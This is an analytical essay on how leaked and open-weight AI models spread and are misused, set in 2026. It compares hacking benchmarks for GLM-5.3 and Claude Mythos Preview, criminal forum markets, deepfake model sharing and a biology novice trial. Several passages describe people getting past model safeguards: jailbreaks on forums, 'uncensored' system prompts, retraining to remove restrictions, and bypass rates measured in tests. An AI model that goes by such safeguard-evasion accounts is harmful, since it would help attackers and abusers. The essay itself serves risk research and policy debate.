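These three programs were cheaper to use than a leaked language model because they ran on ordinary computers. This kept the setup cost (S) and the cost per use (v) small in the formula for an outsider's total bill. The programs were also narrower than a model. EternalBlue became less useful as people patched the flaw it exploited, whereas a model that can find new flaws doesn't depend on any particular one.

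The speed of the attacks makes the quick arrival of legal alternatives to leaked models less reassuring. Llama 2 made the LLaMA leak unimportant after four and a half months, but WannaCry and NotPetya both happened within that same length of time after EternalBlue's release. If a leaked model could carry out serious attacks, the harm might come before anyone published an equivalent. An equivalent open model would make the leak less important, but it would not make anyone safer because it would add to the number of attackers.

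### The leaks that stay secret

People know about all these cases because somebody posted the files publicly. A thief who wants an advantage over rivals has good reason to keep them secret. The public record is therefore biased toward leaks that gave a capability to everyone. It includes nearly all of those, but perhaps very few thefts that gave a capability to just one more party.

The public record can overstate how often stolen models spread and understate how often restrictions fail. Suppose outsiders steal ten models. Two of the thieves post the files online, where they spread around the world within days, and the other eight, all governments, keep theirs secret. Someone who studied the public record would find only the two leaks and might conclude that every stolen model spreads this way, when only a fifth did. They would also count two failures of restrictions instead of ten.

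In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group had used versions of some of the NSA's tools since March 2016, 13 months before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group might have captured the tools when the NSA used them in an attack. Other researchers link the group to China. If they are right, a second state had the capability for more than a year with no public sign that it had spread.

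The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights up to December 2025. The break-in at NovelAI looks like an exception. Hackers took the company's image models, though these were small, specialised and far from the frontier. LLaMA and Miqu got out through people who had permission to hold the files, rather than through break-ins.

Two incidents in 2026 exposed AI companies' source code. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that Anthropic accidentally published 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, because of a packaging error. The code could show competitors how Anthropic built the tool, but they would still need a model to run with it. OECD's *Suno AI Exposed for Scraping Copyrighted Music and User Data Breach* (2026) reports that a hacker took source code and customer data from the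 music generator Suno. The breach revealed how Suno had collected its training data, which might help an imitator, but the report does not list model weights among the stolen material.

Outsiders have also used closed models without permission. The largest known example is the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic described in its distillation accusations. Their users received Claude's answers but not its weights. A developer can end this kind of access by closing the accounts once it notices them, but the users keep what they learned from the answers and any models they trained on them.

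Nobody outside the companies and governments concerned has been able to observe what happens after someone steals a frontier model. The best evidence comes from models that were a step behind the leaders when they leaked, and none had capabilities as dangerous as those of Claude Mythos Preview. A stolen frontier model might spread as quickly as LLaMA did if the thief posted it. But it would be much larger, and so harder to run at home, and a legal alternative might take longer to match it.

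A secret theft can also become a public leak later. The Shadow Brokers first announced that they had NSA tools in August 2016, eight months before they released EternalBlue. The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft about the flaw after learning that the tools were no longer secret, so Microsoft had a patch ready a month before the release. An AI developer could likewise give defenders time to prepare by warning them that a model had been stolen, if it discovers the theft.

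## From Claude Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3: one restricted capability in 2026

In 2026, outsiders obtained something close to a restricted frontier capability, the ability to turn software flaws into working attacks, without stealing anything. Most of the steps between Anthropic's restriction and the free download have public dates.

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to trusted defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months (SC Media, *More Mythos-like models are coming*).

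### Less than five months

Finding a flaw is easier than building an attack that exploits it, and open models became good at finding flaws first. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, the security company Semgrep tested it on one common type of flaw, in which an application doesn't properly check whether a user may see the data they ask for. GLM-5.2 had an F1 score of 39 percent, and the best Claude model in the test, Opus 4.6, had 37 percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of reported flaws that are real and the share of real flaws that the model reports. GLM-5.2 cost about $0.17 per flaw found, roughly an eighth as much as the leading closed models. But Drew Dennison, Semgrep's co-founder, told SC Media that no open model was close to Mythos at building attacks.

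Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to its download page, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from post-training, the later stages of training. Z.ai therefore had to pay only for post-training, as DeepSeek did when it turned V3 into R1. Z.ai wrote that the model's hacking ability developed faster than it expected. Axios reports that the company had the model practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments, so the ability was not entirely accidental.

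Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, then published them under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It also built in safeguards and limited the most sensitive functions of its own service to verified users. Those measures did little to restrict the downloaded version. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, and other developers released altered versions within days of the launch.

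Two weeks after the announcement was 28 August, 143 days (4.7 months) after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The Italian site noze's *GLM-5.3* confirms that the weights were not out on 18 August, and Z.ai published them before the month ended, so the interval was between 134 and 146 days whatever the exact release date. Anthropic had expected even closed competitors to take longer than this open model did.

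Anthropic was using Mythos Preview before announcing it, but the start of that use is harder to date. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic finished training the model underlying Mythos 5, a later version, in mid-February. The interval grows by 51 days to 194 days, or 6.4 months, if Mythos Preview came from the same training run and Anthropic began using it as soon as training finished, but both conditions are guesses.

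### What GLM-5.3 equals

The claim that GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview rests mainly on Anthropic's Chrome test, which used ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 produced 50 complete attacks in 410 attempts (12.2 percent), and Mythos Preview produced 56 in 410 (13.7 percent). If the attempts were independent, a difference this small could easily be chance, because the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from a 3-point advantage for GLM-5.3 to a 6-point advantage for Mythos Preview.

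However, the attempts were probably not independent. ExploitBench has 41 flaws, so 410 attempts most likely means ten per flaw. Fifty successes could mean that GLM-5.3 always succeeds on five flaws or occasionally succeeds on many. The difference would matter a lot to an attacker who needs to exploit one particular flaw.

Anthropic also ran an internal test in which a model has to take full control of a program. GLM-5.3 did so in 4 percent of the tasks and Mythos Preview in 6 percent, according to *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026). The GLM-5.3 figure comes from 100 randomly selected tasks. Kumari reports that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded on none of them. Four successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate from 1 to 10 percent, so the test doesn't show which of the two leading models is better.

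Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with the newer Mythos 5. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in code and confirm that they are real, Z.ai reported 84.5 percent for GLM-5.3 and 83.8 percent for Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, it reported 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3 and 78.0 percent for Mythos 5. According to The Standard, nobody had independently verified these results.

Z.ai also ran a timed test of how well models build attacks. GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and Mythos 5 completed 181. After six hours the totals were 130 and 247, so the gap had grown from 76 tasks to 117. It would probably be larger still for an attacker who can leave a model running for a day.

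| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ExploitBench, complete attacks | 50 of 410 | Mythos Preview, 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic | Internal test, full control | 4% | Mythos Preview, 6% |
| Z.ai | CyberGym | 84.5% | Mythos 5, 83.8% |
| Z.ai | ExploitBench, score | 54.4% | Mythos 5, 78.0% |
| Z.ai | Attack tasks in six hours | 130 | Mythos 5, 247 |
| Irregular | Multistage attacks | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra, 9 of 10 |

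GLM-5.3's two ExploitBench results, 54.4 percent and 50 in 410, measure different things. The 54.4 percent score includes credit for the earlier stages of an attack, as in NIST's assessment of Kimi K3. The companies may also have given the model different tools and amounts of time.

A good CyberGym score doesn't mean a model will find many new flaws either. According to noze, the paper that introduced CyberGym reported 759 program crashes, but people who checked them confirmed only nine previously unknown vulnerabilities.

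GLM-5.3 therefore matches Mythos Preview on Anthropic's chosen tests of building attacks, but it matches Mythos 5 only on Z.ai's test of finding flaws. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, Mythos Preview was no longer the best closed model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had already beaten Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, according to SC Media. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten multistage attacks in a test by Irregular, while GLM-5.3 completed three of 13. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* cautions that the two tests were not identical.

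CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, 12 days before Anthropic's. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that the model was about four months behind the American frontier on a combination of CAISI's cyber tests. Kumari notes that the American models in the comparison included some that only vetted users could reach. Four months before the end of August was late April, shortly after Mythos Preview appeared, so CAISI's estimate and Anthropic's comparison agree reasonably well. The estimate is also at the short end of the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured for slightly older open models.

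Agreement between Anthropic and Z.ai would be weaker evidence, because both companies benefit if people think GLM-5.3 is nearly as good as Mythos. Z.ai sells access to its models, is adding code auditing to its programming product, and presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to models that only a few companies control. Anthropic sells closed models, accuses Z.ai of copying from them, and filed to go public in October. A dangerous open competitor with weak safeguards supports Anthropic's case for controlled access.

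CAISI doesn't sell models, but it is part of a government that competes with China over AI. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October and found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). The result supports Z.ai's claim of a large improvement but doesn't show how close GLM-5.3 is to Mythos.

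### What the $20 price leaves out

For one of the attacks Anthropic built with Z.ai's models, a researcher gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, public information about two known flaws, and the model combined the flaws into a working attack. This took 20 minutes of the researcher's attention and eight hours of model time. Anthropic put the cost at $20.40, using Z.ai's list prices.

The $20.40 covers only tokens. At an assumed $150 an hour, the researcher's 20 minutes would add $50. The price also excludes the years of experience that helped the researcher choose a suitable task, and the work of discovering the flaws, which were already public. The $20.40 was for a job that succeeded, and if only one such job in eight worked, roughly GLM-5.3's success rate on the Chrome flaws, each success would cost about $165 in tokens. A criminal would still have to find people with vulnerable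 software and get the attack to them.

An attacker who pays list prices also depends on Z.ai not closing the account. Running the weights privately avoids this but may cost more. At the Amazon rate quoted earlier, one H100 costs about $48 for eight hours, and the model may need several. Even a bill ten times as high as Anthropic's would be small next to a specialist's wages, so the factors missing from the estimate add more difficulty than expense.

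The cost of other attacks varies widely. Researchers at the security company Claroty built working attacks on supermarket refrigeration systems in 28 minutes for about $6 in AI use, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”*. Anthropic's security team put the cost of Mythos Preview's attacks on recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows at roughly $2,000 each. The targets are too different for these figures to show a trend.

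### What the head start achieved

Anthropic gave defenders almost five months by delaying access. Participants in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

Vulnerabilities were fixed much more slowly than they were found. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* gives Anthropic's figures for open-source software as of June. A scan of more than 1,000 projects had produced 23,019 findings, 6,202 of them serious by Anthropic's estimate. Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 projects, which had patched 97 of them.

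The 97 repairs are 6 percent of the reported vulnerabilities and 0.4 percent of all the findings. If they took the ten weeks since Mythos Preview's announcement, the projects were fixing about ten flaws a week. At that pace, they would have fixed about 200 by the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, and clearing the reports already waiting would have taken almost three more years. The pace probably increased, because maintainers need time to begin and Anthropic had only recently reported many of the flaws. Some findings were also bound to be duplicates or harmless. The Atlantic Council attributes the findings to the Mythos version that Anthropic released in June, though some may have come from earlier versions.

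The main shortage was of developers, who have to read each report, decide whether the flaw is dangerous and write a repair that doesn't break anything else. Many are volunteers. The lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, said the rate of security reports had doubled in a year. Giving Mythos to more people to search for flaws would have added to the backlog unless they also helped with the repairs.

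The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to another 70 companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Lawfare. In June, the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's newest model, and Anthropic temporarily disabled customers' access. OpenAI offered the similarly capable GPT-5.5 more openly, with fewer restrictions for customers who could prove they were legitimate defenders. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that restrictions like Anthropic's are excessive and probably harm security in the long run. The patch figures support only part of this argument, since more access helps only organisations with the staff to act on what they find.

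Attackers can also work backwards from a published repair to attack people who haven't installed it. Epoch AI's researchers showed this when they used GLM-5.3 to build the attacks on Firefox that cost roughly $1,000 each. They were studying the patch gap, the time between a repair's publication and its installation.

The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that the security analyst Himanshu Anand used a language model to turn published fixes for React, a popular tool for building websites, into a working attack in half an hour. Experienced specialists used to need days to do this. In another case, he reported a serious flaw in an online shop and learned that ten people had already reported it in the previous six weeks. With so many researchers finding the same flaw, attackers may have found it too.

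The length of the patch gap depends on the user. A large company can install an update overnight, but a hospital or a small shop may take months. The organisations that most needed the head start probably benefited least, because those in Project Glasswing were presumably among the better prepared.

### Would an open Mythos have been manageable?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it warned that the fallout could be severe if such capabilities spread to people who would not use them safely. Three days later, Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. On 17 August, three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open models with strong hacking skills.

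Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, disagreed. In April, he called much of the reaction fearmongering in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, although he accepted that cyberattacks were a more tangible risk than those behind earlier worries about open models. Around the beginning of October, when GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He argued that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, there would have been more security incidents, but the world would have been more or less fine.

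Lambert treats GLM-5.3's August release as a test of what a Mythos release in April would have done. But by August, defenders had had almost five months of warning and had made some repairs, while in April they would have had no time to prepare. The slow pace of repairs helps Lambert's argument, though. If defenders had fixed only a few hundred of the flaws by August, the software GLM-5.3 could attack was not much safer than the software a leaked Mythos could have attacked in April.

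A month is also too short to conclude much. Attackers took four weeks to turn EternalBlue into WannaCry, but about a year to build many ransomware families from Babuk. Criminals first have to set up a new model and learn where it helps, and victims can take months to notice a break-in.

Even before GLM-5.3, Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* argued that a somewhat weaker model that criminals could run privately mattered more than a stronger one that Anthropic controlled, because the weaker model could help with many stages of an attack. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* was calmer, arguing that criminals with open models may do billions of dollars of damage, but that the damage would be visible, so society could respond as it grew. This depends on how quickly the damage grows, since governments can't respond to an attack that spreads around the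 world in a day.

### The disclosures of October 2026

In the third week of October, several serious flaws became public, and security specialists began to call the month "Black October". The two most important were in PHP, a programming language that about 70 percent of websites use. They could let an attacker take over the computer that runs a site.

Sundararajan reports in *Black October* that two groups found the flaws, Calif with OpenAI's models and Wiz, which belongs to Google, with Google's. Researchers had raised the possibility of such attacks in 2004 but had not been able to make one work. Both groups were defenders using closed models, and they found the flaws several months after Anthropic had given other defenders Mythos Preview. Despite that head start, some very serious flaws had evidently remained undiscovered or unrepaired.

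The PHP developers planned to publish the fix on 21 October and gave users 18 hours' notice to prepare. Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* reports that details leaked within hours, after someone accidentally released a video demonstration, and that a security company published its version of the fix six hours early. Governments advised organisations to take affected systems offline. After the announcement, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, detected millions of attempts to exploit the flaws.

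Some attackers exploited the flaws without the leak. Amazon reported that they were doing so as early as 17 October, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *The Hackening*. He also cites an analysis of 7.2 million PHP websites. Of the sites that revealed their PHP version, 46 percent used one that the developers no longer supported. The PHP developers fixed some of these versions too, but many site owners would still have had to install the update by hand.

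That week, GitLab, which makes software development tools, fixed a flaw with the highest severity rating, and Oracle fixed one in its Java language. Microsoft issued its largest update ever, fixing more than 1,400 flaws, many of which researchers had apparently found with Claude. Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) cites Epoch AI figures on a group of large technology companies and open-source projects, which now disclose 600 critical vulnerabilities in a typical month, up from a couple of dozen a few years ago.

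These disclosures are partly good news, because defenders can repair the flaws they disclose. Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) points out that a rise in disclosed vulnerabilities does not mean that successful attacks have risen at the same rate. But each disclosure opens a patch gap, and it is harder for defenders to keep up with 600 a month than with two dozen.

On 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but admitted he was nervous about it and no longer thought "fine" was the right word. He now expects an expensive change in how the whole industry maintains software, and gives more credit to people who had warned of an unstable period. He still thinks finding a flaw is only one step towards harm. Epoch AI's Firefox attack, for example, works only if the attacker can get the victim to visit a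 prepared website.

The October events support the warning that AI would uncover more dangerous flaws than the industry could easily repair, but they don't settle the dispute between Lambert and his critics. They provide little evidence about open weights, because the best-documented discoveries came from closed models.

### Which attacks involved open models

The table lists attacks from 2026 in which investigators or journalists suspected AI. None of these reports names GLM-5.3.

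| Attack | AI named in the reports |
|---|---|
| Taiwan's government, reported in August | Open-source AI agents |
| PHP websites, from 17 October | None |
| More than 100 companies, reported 19 October | AI agents, model not named |
| Hundreds of organisations, reported 21 October | A tool called ARTEX, model not named |
| 400 Latin American financial institutions, reported in October | Models from Anthropic, Moonshot AI and SpaceXSI |
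| Refrigeration in French supermarkets, October | None confirmed |

The Latin American case has the clearest link to an open-weight developer. Mother Jones, citing The Information, reports that hackers largely automated the attacks with models from Anthropic, Moonshot AI and SpaceXSI, the new name of Elon Musk's xAI. Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models but also sells access to them, and the report doesn't specify whether the hackers used the published weights or the paid service. The Anthropic model was closed, and the hackers got past some of its safeguards, so they might have been able to carry out the attacks without an open-weight model.

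The security company Dream found that the attackers in the Taiwan attack had used open-source AI agents, but that doesn't show they used an open model. An agent is a program that directs a model, and an open-source agent can direct a closed one. The attackers also can't have used a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3, because Dream reported the attack in the week Z.ai announced the model, before its weights were public.

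The Center for AI Safety found much speculation but no public confirmation that attackers had used AI against the French supermarkets. Claroty's cheap attack on the same refrigeration systems shows only that AI could have helped.

The absence of GLM-5.3 from these reports is weak evidence that attackers aren't using it. A closed model's developer has records of accounts and requests, so it can investigate misuse and publish what it finds. No such records exist when someone runs downloaded weights on their own machines, so investigators would have to recover those machines or find traces of a particular model in the attack itself. Closed models therefore probably make up a larger share of public reports than of actual attacks.

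## From availability to use: what people do with open models

Attack reports capture only the last stage of misuse. Before an open model does any harm, someone has to download it, get it running, try to misuse it and succeed. As a formula,

successful misusers = downloads × people per download × share who run the model × share who try to misuse it × share who succeed

Suppose a model is downloaded 1 million times, but by only 200,000 people, because many downloads are repeats or automated. Half of those people get the model running, one in 1,000 of those who do tries to cause harm, and one in ten of those who try succeeds. That leaves ten people who cause harm. The share who try and the share who succeed matter most, and nobody has measured either.

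The formula also leaves out people who misuse a model through someone else's copy, such as customers of a website that one of the ten misusers builds around that copy.

Researchers have five main ways to estimate use:

| Measure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Copies fetched from a particular site | Includes repeats and unused copies |
| Derivative models | Altered versions that people publish | Omits versions that people keep private |
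| Internet scans | Machines that answer requests from strangers | Omits machines that are closed to outsiders |
| Criminal market listings | Services on offer and their asking prices | Sellers exaggerate, and sales are seldom visible |
| Recorded incidents | Harm that somebody noticed and reported | Investigators often can't identify the model |

Derivative models are better evidence of use than downloads, because making one requires working with the original. They are also far fewer. Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open image model, in August 2024. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that the most popular version of Flux had over 1.2 million downloads in a month, while Hugging Face listed just over 3,000 Flux variants.

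### Scanning for machines that run open models

To find open models in use, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys scanned the internet for machines running Ollama, a free program that lets people run models on their own hardware. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it is installed on, but the machine's owner can change a setting to accept requests from anyone. Over 293 days, the companies found 175,108 machines opened this way in 130 countries, according to SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*.

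That total includes every machine that appeared during almost ten months. The researchers saw 36 percent of them only once, while about 23,000 persistent machines accounted for most of the activity. In April 2026, another researcher found roughly 25,000 open Ollama servers, according to AI Productivity's *25,000 Ollama Servers Left Open to the Internet, 30% in the EU*. The article calls this a 22-fold increase on the 1,139 that Cisco Talos had found seven months earlier. But SentinelOne and Censys found far more than 1,139 in their own scan, so most of that increase probably comes from different search methods.

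The researchers could read the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model, for roughly a quarter of the models they observed, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax. They judged that the prompts of 7.5 percent of these models could enable harmful activity, such as hacking, fraud or harassment. That is just under 2 percent of all the models observed, but the prompts of the other three quarters are unknown.

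An instruction that could enable harm doesn't prove harmful intent, since a novelist or a security tester may also want a model that never refuses. SentinelLABS separately counted 201 machines with standard "uncensored" instructions, which explicitly remove safeguards. This is only about 0.1 percent of the machines, but it is a minimum because the researchers could count only instructions that were visible and followed a recognisable template.

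The scan missed everyone who left Ollama's default setting unchanged and everyone who used other software, such as llama.cpp or vLLM. Criminals have good reason not to expose their machines to the internet, so the 7.5 percent figure can't be applied to users of open models in general. The researchers also couldn't see what people asked the models to do.

The owner of an open machine may not be the person misusing it. Outsiders can send it requests for free, while the owner pays for the electricity and hardware. The models are usually small, and the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. These small models can write spam and phishing messages in bulk, but the scan provides little evidence about who is using the open models that are best at hacking.

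### How quickly sexual deepfakes spread

Misuse can grow fast when it takes hardly any skill, as it has with image models. A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording of an identifiable person. Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute studied Civitai, a website where people share image models. They collected every model tagged "Celebrity" because almost all of them were for making lifelike pictures of a particular real person.

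They found 34,439 such models, with 14.9 million downloads. The first appeared in November 2022, the month Civitai opened and less than three months after Stable Diffusion's release. People may have shared similar models elsewhere before then. Uploads rose sharply in August 2024, when Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 that December.

Some of these models were not for sexual images. Uploaders tagged 14.5 percent of them "sexy" and fewer than 1 percent "nude" or "nsfw", though they had a reason to avoid such tags because Civitai prohibits sexual depictions of real people. In a closer study of about 2,000 deepfake models on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96 percent depicted women, and the researchers found no sign that anyone had consented. Some targets were hardly public figures, such as a woman with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

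Just 2,804 people uploaded all these models, and one of them uploaded 975. Downloads averaged about 5,300 per uploader, so most users could download a free model that someone else had adapted instead of adapting one themselves. Tips totaled roughly $1,500, or about 50 cents per uploader, so money was probably not the main motive.

Downloads are an imperfect measure here too. One person may have downloaded dozens of models, and a single model can produce any number of images. The study also excludes models that people shared privately.

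Prices for finished images also seem to have fallen, though the evidence here is only two observations. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, quote a 2023 advertisement on a cybercrime forum that offered fake nude pictures for $1 each, or 90 for $75. By the end of 2025, some services were free, according to Ciancaglini and Sancho's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, a report from the security company TrendAI. Hughes and colleagues suggest that researchers could track such prices to measure how well safeguards work. If safeguards make an image harder to produce, people should charge more for it.

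Closed models can cause the same harm if their safeguards are weak. In early 2026, people used Grok, the model built into the social network X, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Open weights had already made this kind of abuse possible with a small effort, but Grok briefly let people do it without having to find, install or adapt anything.

The best figures over several years are for child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and works to remove it, identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025 (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). This was 14 percent more than in 2024, which implies about 7,000 that year.

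The number of videos the foundation found rose much faster, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, according to Fortune. If the yearly totals include these videos, the number of still images fell from about 7,000 to 4,600. Reports to the foundation that contained AI material rose from 193 to 491, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). On 5 October 2026, the foundation said it had found more AI-generated abuse imagery in the first six months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

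The 265-fold rise in videos is less informative than it sounds, because it starts from only 13. Still, more than 3,000 videos in a year is a large amount of new abuse material, and it appeared very quickly. The foundation counts what its analysts find and what people report, so the figures depend on how hard people look. They don't show which models offenders used. Hughes and colleagues cite research that found offenders retraining models to get around restrictions. Retraining usually requires the weights, so open models almost certainly account for some of the material, but their share is unknown.

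### What criminals pay for

Most criminal hackers and fraudsters whose habits researchers can observe seem to prefer closed models. Hughes and colleagues, led from the University of Cambridge, collected 97,895 AI-related discussions from cybercrime forums, covering November 2022 to December 2025. They used software to sort the discussions by topic and read more than 3,200 closely. They later added discussions up to 10 July 2026.

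Until late 2024, sellers on these forums often advertised "dark AI", chatbots supposedly specially trained for crime and free of safeguards. Many forum members asked for free access, but few described any success. The developers of one well-known service admitted that it ran on GPT-J 6B, a small open model, and that anyone could get equal or better results elsewhere. According to *AI's Criminal Underground Revealed*, an earlier study by Zilong Lin and colleagues at Indiana University found that most such services were not very effective at producing malicious code, phishing emails or fake websites.

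Forum members turned instead to jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests to get past the safeguards of mainstream models. After late 2024, jailbreaks became harder to find, and most stopped working within about a week. Some members then shared jailbreaks for open models running offline. These jailbreaks keep working, but the models were slower, needed expensive hardware and gave worse answers.

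From January 2026, forum members used Claude widely, mostly for the ordinary programming that an illegal business needs. A request to build a customer database looks innocent whoever sends it, so the user may not need a jailbreak or an open model.

Criminals can also get closed models cheaply. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), a report from the security company Okta, found resellers offering access at 70 to 90 percent below the official price. Some sell stolen accounts, while others open many fake accounts to collect free trial credits. One reseller of Claude had nearly 900 active users. The owners of stolen accounts are billed for the usage, and one organisation's bill had reached almost $1 million by the time it discovered the fraud.

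Some people who buy this access aren't criminals. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that developers in China, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, can buy it through unofficial resellers for as little as 10 percent of the usual price.

Criminals at the low end of the market often default to free tools and stolen accounts, according to Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026). Services made for criminals cost more. Paubox reports one that starts at about $8, and the security company Group-IB found others starting at $30 a month, with more than 1,000 users in total, according to Briefly's *For the price of Netflix, crooks can rent AI crime ops*.

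| Option | Reported price | Drawback for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen or resold account | 10 to 30 percent of the official price | The developer can close it at any time |
| Basic criminal chatbot | From $8 to $30 | Often a mainstream or open model under another name |
| Xanthorox, a criminal chatbot and coding tool | $300 a month | Apparently runs on mainstream models |
| Professional criminal system | Thousands of dollars | The seller's claims are hard to check |
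| Open model run privately | Cost of buying or renting hardware | Slower and weaker, according to forum members |

These are asking prices, and Rapid7 warns that they change quickly because of fraud, rebranding and police action. Sellers also misdescribe their products. The makers of Xanthorox say it runs on their own machines, but Ciancaglini and Sancho found strong signs that it secretly passes requests to mainstream models such as Google's. Group-IB describes the $30 services as self-hosted, but some of them may also be passing requests to outside models.

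The discounts help explain why few criminals run large open models. In the earlier example, renting 16 chips to run Kimi K3 cost about $95 an hour. For the same money, a criminal could buy $320 to $950 worth of access to a leading closed model and would not need to know how to manage a server. Paying a third-party host to run an open model would also be cheap, but hosts can refuse service too.

Losing access to an AI model is a particular problem for some recent malicious programs, which use one to write new code after infecting a computer. If the model's developer notices and cancels the account, those programs lose that ability on every infected computer at once. A program called PromptLock avoided this by downloading an open model to each computer it infected. But the model was an 11-gigabyte file, and Ciancaglini and Sancho think a download that large is unlikely to go unnoticed for long.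 PromptLock also turned out to match a demonstration by researchers at New York University, so it is not evidence that criminals have adopted the method.

The forum evidence has gaps. Successful criminals have little reason to explain their methods in public, and neither organised gangs nor government hackers rely on these forums. AI companies' threat reports cover some of these more skilled attackers. Anthropic, for example, reported that a group suspected of links to China had used Claude in an espionage campaign. But these reports leave out attackers who run open models privately.

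Preferences may also have changed since the study ended. The forum data stop seven weeks before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, and members' main complaint about open models was that they were worse. ReliaQuest reports that some forum users are moving to open-weight models with fewer safeguards. If developers of closed models keep improving their safeguards while open models stay only a few months behind, more criminals will have a reason to switch to open ones.

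### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

An AI model can produce a finished deepfake, but someone who wants to make a virus still has to do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI models help with that work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet.

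Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025 and worked alone, without instructions from staff. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together these resemble the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

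Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. By a standard approximation, raising that chance to 90 percent would take roughly 440 people in each group.

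Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in the trial, including two simpler ones. They estimated that AI access multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore range from cutting that chance by about a quarter to more than doubling it. They chose this analysis after the trial had ended, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis.

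AI models did seem to help people get started. Participants who had them were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, and they finished about six days earlier. They had more trouble with the DNA task because the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, such as how healthy cells look or how to keep a sample clean, which may be easier to learn from video than from text. But in the cell-growing task, tacit knowledge was less of a barrier than the researchers expected, and more than half of the internet group succeeded without a teacher. The participants who used the models most were not clearly more successful than the rest, so knowing what to ask and spotting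 wrong answers may matter more than the amount of advice.

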